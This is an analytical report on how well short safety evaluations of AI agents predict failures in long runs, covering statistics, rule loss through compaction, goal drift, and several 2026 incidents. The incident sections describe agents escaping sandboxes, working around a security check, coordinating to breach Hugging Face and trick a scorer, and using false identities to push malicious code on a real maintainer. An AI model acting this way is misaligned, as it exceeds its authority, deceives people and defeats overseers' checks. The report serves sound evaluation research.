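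Zhao applied this to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the original task suite, the results were evidence against a constant or falling hazard. The newer suite gave mixed results. In an analysis limited to tasks for which METR had timed people directly, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise in hazard.

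The calculation also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task. If long tasks are harder in other ways, the hazard could appear to rise even if time spent working has no effect. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. Until they do, the time-horizon data are a poor basis for choosing *k*.

The models' predictions differ most at high reliability. Ord notes that the power-law model and METR's logistic model fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. Most safety claims concern success rates of 99% or higher.

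### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

The rule of three uses only whether each run failed, but an evaluator can learn more from how close the agent came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for single requests to a language model, including requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals.

For each request, the researchers estimated the probability that the model would produce the harmful output, even if a typical answer was harmless. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and looked at the ten highest scores in the test sample. Among high scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending this line gives an estimate of how dangerous the worst request in a much larger sample would be.

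In misuse tests that used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the worst request among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The rule of three would be nearly useless here, since 900 requests without a failure are compatible with 300 failures in 90,000. Across all the worst-request misuse forecasts, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) continues this approach, using estimates of each request's risk to forecast the chance that the worst of many unseen requests exceeds a chosen risk level.

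These forecasts extrapolate to more requests, not to longer runs. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests come from the same distribution as deployment requests. But a request that arrives 20 hours into a run comes with a history that no request in a short test has. An evaluator could apply the method to situations from the twentieth hour, but would first need runs that lasted that long.

The method also takes much more computation for agents. Jones and colleagues could often read a probability directly from the model because they were looking for particular words. When they looked for useful instructions in any wording, they had to sample at least 100 answers per request. For an agent, that could mean 100 two-hour runs of each scenario.

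### What an extrapolation takes for granted

To apply the result of 1,000 short tests to a day of real use, an evaluator who knew *k* would still have to assume that the tests contain the same kinds of task as deployment, that the runs are independent, that graders detect the failures, that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and that hours are the right measure of exposure.

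More computing power does not make these assumptions safer. In a 2011 article looking back at their paper *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so doubts about the test software and the method of recognising failures had become more important.

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. They knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. If a test is harsher than real use, as Anthropic's weakened sandbox probably is, the bound will be conservative. But short tests can leave out some kinds of work. A day-long migration of a company's database may require the agent to undo changes it made that morning, which a two-hour task never requires.

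Runs are not independent when many of them repeat the same few situations. According to figures cited by Zhao, all the attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases in METR's data, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Suppose the 1,000 clean runs consist of 40 attempts at each of 25 scenarios, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario. The evaluator then has only 25 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 11% per run instead of 0.3%.

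Reports of zero failures often don't show how many independent trials were run. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one such result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, each with 30 attempts, and Google's allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. An evaluator cannot apply the rule of three to these numbers as if they were counts of independent trials. A rate of "0%" without the number of trials is even less useful, because it may be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

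If graders miss failures, the bound rises in inverse proportion to the share they catch. If they catch only half, the 1,000 clean runs bound *H*(2) at 0.006, and the daily risk under a constant hazard at about 7% instead of 3.5%. Graders who check only whether the agent finished the job can easily miss that many. In *ShellBench* (2026), 8,340 of 53,100 agent runs failed a safety criterion, but nearly a third of those (2,589) met every criterion for correct work, so someone who checked only the results would have found no fault with them.

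*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grades each run twice. The task's original grader checks the final state, and a second program also reads the agent's messages and the record of its actions. The second program can catch mistakes such as repeating a change without checking whether the first attempt worked. Such checks matter more in long runs, where a later step can cover up an earlier mistake.

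If an agent broke a rule only when it was sure nobody was evaluating it, it would never break the rule in a test it recognised, and the bound would apply to tests but not to deployment.

Whether to measure failures per hour or per event depends on what causes them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that flight-control software is most likely to cause an accident at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. For an agent, the comparable events may be obstacles such as a denied permission or a compaction. Suppose each of the 1,000 two-hour tests contained ten obstacles, and a normal day of work also contains ten. The agent has passed 10,000 obstacles, which gives an upper bound of 0.03% per obstacle and 0.3% per day. Counting hours instead would give 3.5% per day. Tests with no obstacles would give no bound, however long they lasted.

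*R2A-Sales* (2026), a benchmark for sales agents, shows that assuming a constant hazard per turn can badly underestimate later failures. Software found a first failure in 13% of 10,944 conversations by the end of the second turn. An evaluator who stopped there and assumed a constant hazard would have predicted failures in about 24% by the end of the fourth. The actual figure was 72%, because most first failures came in turns three and four. The failures were labelled automatically, and their concentration in those turns may reflect what customers asked for at that point rather than the number of turns.

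### Which safety claims short tests support

Short tests are excellent evidence for some kinds of claim that a developer's safety case may contain. One reproducible failure proves that an agent can fail in that way. This holds regardless of *k* or how closely the tests resemble ordinary use, although a very artificial test may exaggerate how much the failure matters. Kaur argues that a reproduced failure can settle whether a model is capable of something, but that a record without failures barely lowers the probability that the model has a rare capability.

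Short tests can also show that one model is worse than another under the same conditions, as tests in Anthropic's weakened sandbox did for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. The order could reverse in longer runs. For example, if one model fails in 1% of two-hour runs and its hazard is constant, it would fail in 11% of 24-hour runs. A second model that fails in only 0.5% of two-hour runs, but whose hazard rises over time with *k* = 2, would fail in 51% of 24-hour runs.

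A claim that an agent cannot complete a task can hold within a stated budget of attempts. Evaluators often divide a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own servers, into milestones and test each one from a prepared starting point. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider four milestones with ten failed attempts at each. In their example, if every failure sends a deployed agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts before the evaluator can no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If the agent keeps each milestone it reaches, the number falls to 10.

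A long run is often more like the second case, because the agent still has the files it wrote and the passwords it found. While success remains rare, doubling the number of attempts then multiplies the risk of completing all four milestones by about 16 (*k* is about 4 in the earlier model), compared with 2 if failures erase progress. The result also assumes that an agent that reaches a milestone during deployment is no more likely to pass it than one that starts there in a test, and the tests cannot check this. A developer can therefore support the claim that an agent cannot do something within a given number of attempts only if the developer also states what the agent keeps after a failure.

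Short tests cannot by themselves establish a failure rate for day-long use. A developer claiming one could state the highest *k* at which the claim holds. After 1,000 clean two-hour runs, a claim that the daily risk is below 5% holds only if *k* is at most about 1.14, and a claim that it is below 10% holds only if *k* is at most about 1.43. Reviewers could then ask for evidence that the hazard rises no faster than the stated *k* allows.

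## Experiments on whether safe behaviour changes as a run gets longer

Researchers can test whether the hazard rises during a run by keeping the model and the safety test the same and varying how much work comes first. Such experiments from 2025 and 2026 have given mixed results. Agents often break a rule once compaction has removed it from the conversation. Long histories changed the behaviour of several older or smaller models, but not of some newer ones. Most of the experiments cover tens of steps or at most 200,000 tokens, so they are better evidence about why length might matter than about how an agent behaves after running for a day.

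The experiments also lengthen different things. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three properties that researchers often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how large a model's context window is, and whether information persists from one step or session to the next. Pasting a novel in front of a request makes the context longer but adds no steps. An agent that keeps notes from hundreds of finished tasks can start the next one with an almost empty context.

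A longer run could be less safe because instructions may lose influence as other text accumulates, a summary of earlier steps may omit a rule, early errors may build up, or the agent may meet more obstacles.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's departure over time from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund where each step is one quarter of trading. The agent's main goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but it had instructions to maximise profits first, until the fund met a set target. The researchers varied the length of this first phase, up to 64 steps, then watched for ten more steps to see whether the agent returned to its main goal. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds.

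All four models drifted more after a longer first phase, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested against its main goal in 240 runs. Even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, its only error was keeping a few stocks it should have sold.

A longer first phase adds both text and examples of the agent chasing profit. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions explains little of the drift. When they filled the phase with meaningless replies from the agent, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

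*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models and ten seeds each. In one version, the agent had to maximise profits for 30 steps while emails and news stories pushed it to care about emissions. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed essentially no drift, while GPT-4o mini did drift. This is good evidence against a general decline as runs get longer, though a model that drifts in up to about a quarter of runs could still produce ten runs without drift. The newer models did less well when they had to change goals after 32 steps. Most drifted only a little, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 struggled to return to the main goal.

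The content of the history mattered more than its length. Menon and colleagues had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted during a 30-step run. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and only the two GPT-5 models reliably returned to the original goal. In the version where the goal changed, inherited drift was worse after a 32-step first phase than after a 16-step one, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered from both.

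A user who switches models halfway through a job creates the same situation. It is unclear how far the result generalises. An inherited history had quite a different effect in a second simulation, where the agent ranked patients in an emergency room, but the researchers ran only five seeds of that simulation.

### Instructions in a crowded context

OpenAI has reported that its models remember instructions less well in long runs. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this in 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each agent investigated a fault in a web application and, in its second turn, read a file with eight formatting rules. Between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a long report, which Gamage checked against the rules. Most combinations of model, length and condition had 30 trials.

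Three of the four models with results for each rule obeyed prohibitions less often as the run got longer but kept following requirements. Mistral Large 3, for example, obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. The fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules in 363 trials.

Compliance fell sharply, from 73% to 33%, but the test covered one formatting rule in one model, and that model already broke the rule in more than a quarter of reports at turn 5. Nobody has shown that compliance with other bans, such as one on disclosing passwords, falls at the same rate. The result is still a good reason to distrust a monitor that checks only for required content.

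Gamage also gave the agent descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens and made violations more common. When two of the models received neutral descriptions of similar length instead, 62% to 100% of the extra violations disappeared, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length. Across all the trials, violations rose with the number of tokens but not with the number of turns.

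*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on harmful multi-step tasks that an agent should refuse, with random tokens added to lengthen the conversation to as much as 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high and did not fall with length. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of requests without padding and far fewer at 200,000 tokens, although the paper gives the rate at that length as about 10% in one place and as half the original rate in another.

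Refusal rates alone are a poor measure of safety in these experiments. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast refused less but didn't do more harm, because it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano refused more but also got worse at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than its safety training caused some of the extra refusals.

Random padding had a large effect in this experiment but little in the investment fund, possibly because the fund experiment used less of it. The fund's padded histories replaced at most 32 steps, or roughly 45,000 tokens, while Grok 4 Fast's behaviour changed most sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Padding may therefore matter only in very long contexts. It is also a poor substitute for real work, which leaves an agent with files, results and decisions that affect its next step.

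### Rules that a summary leaves out

Compaction has the best evidence of any of these mechanisms. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, let them work for a while, and then asked them to do something the rule forbade. In one scenario, an agent may not email anyone outside the company. It refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer, but sends it when asked again after compaction.

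Seven models from different developers attempted nine such tasks three times in each condition. They never broke the rule when it was in view, but broke it in 30% of attempts after a single compaction. For 81 of the compacted conversations, three AI judges decided by majority vote whether the summary had kept the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 conversations where the summary kept it, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where it did not. Agents that had never received the rule did the forbidden thing 47% of the time, so losing the rule had about the same effect as never stating it.

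Chen then used one model, GLM-5.1, to separate the effect of deleting the rule from the effect of conversation length. The model never broke the rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when the rule was added back to the same summary. The two summaries differed only in the rule, so its absence must have caused the violations. Swapping summaries between models produced a similar result. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of attempts when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

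Every test asked the agent directly for the forbidden action and kept the summaries deliberately short, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. Raising the summary limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. Most violations were of arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, and models usually still refused to leak personal data or destroy a live database. In a smaller test, compliance did not decline for policies in a system message that the scaffold protected from compaction.

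*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduced the failure with an email agent. The user asked it to suggest messages to delete but not to act until told to. The agent complied at first. Compaction then dropped the restriction, and when the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

Both experiments force compaction early, so an evaluator can test whether an agent obeys a rule after compaction without waiting for a day-long run to fill the context window. The summaries that a real run would produce after many rounds are harder to reproduce.

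*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on coding and research tasks that allow six to ten hours. The study varied the conversation length at which the scaffold triggers compaction, between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and made two runs for each task and setting. At the 160,000-token setting, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

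In one benchmark, agents have to rebuild a program and may not copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. On average, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though the instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints to be kept. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

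Once a summary drops a rule, nothing later in the conversation restores it, so losses should build up. Within one run, though, they probably build up more slowly than the averages suggest. Only runs with many compactions have a thirtieth summary, and if those runs came mostly from models that drop more rules, the average loss would rise even if no single run got worse.

In these runs, agents began to cheat before the first compaction, while the exact wording of the rules was still in the conversation, so the loss of the rules does not explain when cheating started. A much shorter test could therefore have found this misconduct. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even lead to the loss of the rules, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to repeat them in its summary. Their result does not show whether agents cheat more once the rules are gone.

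The lost rules were hard to detect from task scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, performance barely depended on when compaction happened, because the agents could reread their own files to see what they had built. But a prohibition usually exists only in the conversation, so agents can't recover it from their files. The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary omitted 6% of users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone.

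### Memories of harmless work

Some agents carry short lessons from one task to the next. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether lessons from harmless work make an agent less safe. The model itself doesn't change, but the agent writes down what it learned after each task and retrieves the three most relevant lessons before each new one.

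The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent behaves unsafely. As a control, they removed the lessons and lengthened the agent's ordinary instructions by the same amount. The table gives their results on 100 harmful requests to a web-browsing agent.

| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
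| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The lessons made every model less safe, and the extra length had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues explain that lessons from successful tasks describe how to get things done but rarely cover when to refuse. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents even less safe. Claude's increase was only five cases out of 100 requests, but all five models became less safe, and the effect also appeared on a second benchmark of household tasks.

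In a longer experiment, an agent based on Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 steps on harmless web tasks. Each step is probably a whole task, since the benchmark has 812 tasks. The agent's attack success rate on a separate test rose from about 52% to over 55%, or about 20 more unsafe results out of 657 cases. Each rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a three-point difference could easily be chance if the two measurements were independent. Using the same cases both times makes the comparison more precise, but there is no way to tell by how much without repeated runs or error bars.

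The researchers argue that the change is not random because the rate never returned to its starting level. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they compared every later measurement with the same first one. If the first happened to be low, all the later ones would appear to show a change.

The 800-step result is reasonable evidence that the agent did not become much safer or much less safe over hundreds of harmless tasks. It is too small and isolated to establish a rate of decline or to predict what would happen after 8,000 steps. The larger changes came early in the main experiments, where attack success rose soon after the agents began to store lessons and then levelled off. An evaluator could probably catch most of the effect by testing an agent after a few dozen tasks, as long as the test includes the agent's accumulated memory.

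### Fifteen days in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest simulation, which lasted 15 days. Researchers at Emergence AI put ten agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. The agents could talk, trade, write public posts and vote on new laws. Their rules forbade violence, theft and arson, but they had tools for all three. Four towns each ran on a different model, and a fifth mixed all four.

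The company counted every successful punch, theft and arson as a crime. Ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed none. Ten Gemini 3 Flash agents committed crimes at an almost constant rate throughout the 15 days. In the Grok 4.1 Fast town, violence was extreme and every agent was dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but they all died too.

The model is the best explanation for these differences, since the towns had the same rules, roles and starting conditions. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall outcome was consistent, but they give figures for only one representative run of each. The ten agents in a town also react to one another, so a run is closer to one observation than to ten independent ones.

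The mixed town gives some evidence about how agents influence each other. Grok agents committed crimes in 0.4% of their actions there, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town. The Gemini agents' rate differed less, at 4.2% compared with 5.3% in the all-Gemini town, and two of them committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes. Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, too few to show that the other agents changed their behaviour. Even the Grok comparison is uncertain, because the all-Grok town ended so early that the two rates cover different periods.

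Every town had the same rules, so the simulation cannot show what effect they had. The company also did not compare runs of different lengths, such as an hour or a day, under the same conditions. The straight line means that the Gemini agents committed crimes at a roughly constant rate, so they seem to have been about as dangerous on the second day as on the fourteenth. A one-day test would probably have shown that they were dangerous. In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off, which the paper attributes to saturation or to restraint among the agents. A simpler explanation may be the deaths of seven of the ten agents by the end of the run.

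Totals from runs of different lengths are hard to compare, as the counts of lies show. The Claude agents told the most lies that the company could verify, 18 in 15 days, and most were false claims to have run out of credits. The Grok agents told only four, but they lasted at most four days, so both towns had about one verified lie a day.

### Early errors and repeated obstacles

An agent can make a mistake long before anyone sees its effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, without ever changing the account's name back.

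The researchers used a language model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original error. Half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run, and the visible failure typically came much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored this evidence.

These figures support reviewing the early part of a trajectory, even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. They are weaker evidence that risk is highest at the start, because Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest fault that contributed to each failure, and the earliest of several faults tends to come early. If three or four faults were scattered at random through a run, the first would occur at a median of about 16% to 21% of the way through, which matches the result. Most of the runs were also short, and most of the failures were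 wrong answers, not broken rules.

The remaining explanation is that longer runs contain more obstacles, each with the same chance of a violation. The steady crime in the Gemini town fits this, as does cheating that begins before any compaction. But none of these experiments varied the number of obstacles while keeping the earlier work the same. An evaluator could test the explanation by placing an identical obstacle after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps of real work, and separately by changing the number of obstacles in runs of equal length. If the violation rate per obstacle rose with the amount of earlier work, that would be evidence that the earlier work changes how the agent behaves.

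Theory offers little help in predicting whether safe behaviour changes as a run gets longer. Of the 1,419 papers that Chen and colleagues first collected for *The Horizon Gap*, only ten dealt mainly with why long tasks go wrong, how reliability changes with length, or how to oversee long-running agents. They had to search specifically for more, and they leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

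## Failures in long runs that earlier tests had not shown

Agents have also broken rules during runs of hours or days that were not experiments on run length. These runs involved longer and more realistic work than most of the experiments, but nobody controlled the conditions, so it is harder to tell why an agent misbehaved. Three cases from July 2026 are among the best documented, and run length alone does not explain any of them.

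### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work autonomously for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after adding new tests, training and monitoring.

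The model differed from its predecessors mainly in persistence. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it.

OpenAI's clearest example comes from an internal evaluation in which a model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, which was supposed to block outside access, and then published the result. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

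OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This did little harm, but closing the post quickly would not have been enough if it had contained confidential data.

In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to obtain their private solutions. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check. OpenAI does not say how long this run lasted. It concludes that a monitor has to look at the whole trajectory, because each step can seem acceptable by itself. That is sensible in general, but here the model told the user that it was getting around the check, so a monitor that read only that message could have caught the workaround.

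### What an hour of trying implies

An hour is short compared with some existing capability tests, which run for many hours. A behaviour test with a limit of a few hours could have covered the model's whole attempt to publish, if the test had included conflicting instructions and a sandbox with a weakness the model could find.

But the hour covers only the search for a way out. The model had already done the research, which may have taken much longer, and OpenAI does not report how far into the run the search began. OpenAI's models remembered instructions less well in long runs, so the earlier work could have weakened the influence of the instruction about Slack. If it did, a scenario that began just before publication would have understated the risk.

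The comparison with earlier models suggests that persistence mattered, although those models may also have been worse at finding weaknesses. thezvi argues that a model's failure to find a vulnerability is not reassuring if it was looking for one. A test that counts only successful escapes would score such a model as well behaved. If a more skilled successor then escaped, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the tendency to try was new. Counting attempts as well as escapes would avoid this mistake.

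More repeats would probably have added little. If the model tried to get out in 20% of runs with a suitable obstacle, which seems a cautious reading of "often", an evaluator would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one attempt in 14 such runs. But the runs do need that obstacle, which those in Anthropic's weakened sandbox had.

OpenAI does not describe the evaluations that missed the behaviour, so they may have been too short or may have contained no obstacle of this kind. A test with a realistic obstacle and a time limit of several hours would probably have revealed the failure, and there is little reason to think a day-long test was needed.

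### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A day after that report, OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident, which Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treats as a separate event. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

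METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. About 1,200 of the agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

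Agents could take part in the days-long intrusion without running for days themselves. OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined the intrusion that other agents had started. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, an average of only about 25 for each of the 700 agents.

Run length probably mattered at the beginning. The agent that set up the main message board worked for at least seven hours and concluded that its task was impossible before it asked other agents for help. A two-hour test would have ended before then.

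A longer test of one agent at a time would still have missed most of what followed. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents refused to take part. An evaluator can observe this kind of influence only by running many agents that can reach one another, as OpenAI did by accident, so more repeats in properly separated sandboxes would not have shown it. The 1,200 agents on the message board also count as far fewer than 1,200 independent failures, because most of them found a board that already existed.

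The choice of tasks also mattered. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up about 22% of the 898 total, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were the main cause of the incident. Run length could explain this, but agents given impossible tasks also tend to keep going until their budget runs out, so the effects of run length and task choice are hard to separate.

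OpenAI had seen warning signs before July. During training on 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May an agent gained unintended internet access. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not recognize its significance. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, also describes an assessment of the developers' internal models, in which METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating on a small scale without human knowledge.

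Better monitoring is therefore the remedy with the strongest support. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but did not monitor these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying the incident. Alerts also need a timely response, and nobody acted in time on what the internal team had seen in May.

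The incident is a poor guide to how often agents compromise infrastructure in ordinary use, because OpenAI had left out several of its usual safeguards. In a test built afterwards, this tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when the agents ran with ChatGPT's production scaffold and instructions. However, agents make far more runs in ordinary use than in any evaluation.

### UK AISI's tests on the open internet

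Later in July, UK AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Willison (2026) describes a 34.5-hour timeline of this run.

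Earlier tests had revealed milder misconduct. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that UK AISI had recently reported that every frontier model it tested for cheating had cheated. But UK AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, less capable models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

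UK AISI published the number of runs, so we can estimate how many would be needed to see the failure. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). At those rates, an evaluator would need about 13 runs of Mythos 5 to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and about 100 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are rough because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

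The institute's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested how much evidence about the maintainer it would take to stop Mythos 5 from attacking. The researchers compacted the most serious run into a summary that ended just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns (apparently meaning steps) with simulated tool responses.

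Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would cause harm. An evaluator who only asked the models what was acceptable would have missed this behavior.

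A short test can therefore reveal this failure if it starts from the right point, but that point came from a long run, and an evaluator who had never seen the attack would not have known to choose it. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios in which an agent must solve a hacking challenge, and found the same kind of attack from other models. So evaluators can find the failure without the original history, at least once they know what to look for. This may be harder with newer models. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

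The original test was long, fairly realistic and repeated, and it revealed the failure. But it was realistic partly because the agents could reach real people, and monitoring designed for the test would have made it safer. UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

People disagree about how much the incident shows. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because it has appeared in models from several developers, which all have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the test conditions do not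 represent their public products, according to Business Standard.

The incident is good evidence that these models will sometimes deceive a maintainer to finish a hard task. Nobody had told them to do this. UK AISI misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to treat the challenge as having no permitted solution, but agents also went out of bounds in some correctly configured runs. Mitchell and the developers are right that a hacking test with the filters off cannot show how often agents attack people in ordinary work.

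### What case reports cannot show

A case report rarely includes enough information to calculate a rate. OpenAI does not say how many runs or hours of internal use preceded the pause. It reports no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed, but without the number of runs, readers cannot use the rule of three to calculate an upper bound on the rate.

Even when a report gives the number of runs, the rate may apply only to that test. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its own evaluations for cases where an agent had reached real systems. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports three incidents across six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. UK AISI's figure was one run in 12, almost 2,000 times as high. Mythos 5 was involved in both, and *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's runs also lacked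 the standard safeguards against hacking. The tasks and the agents' access to the internet probably explain much of the difference. An average of the two rates would not be accurate for either test or for ordinary use.

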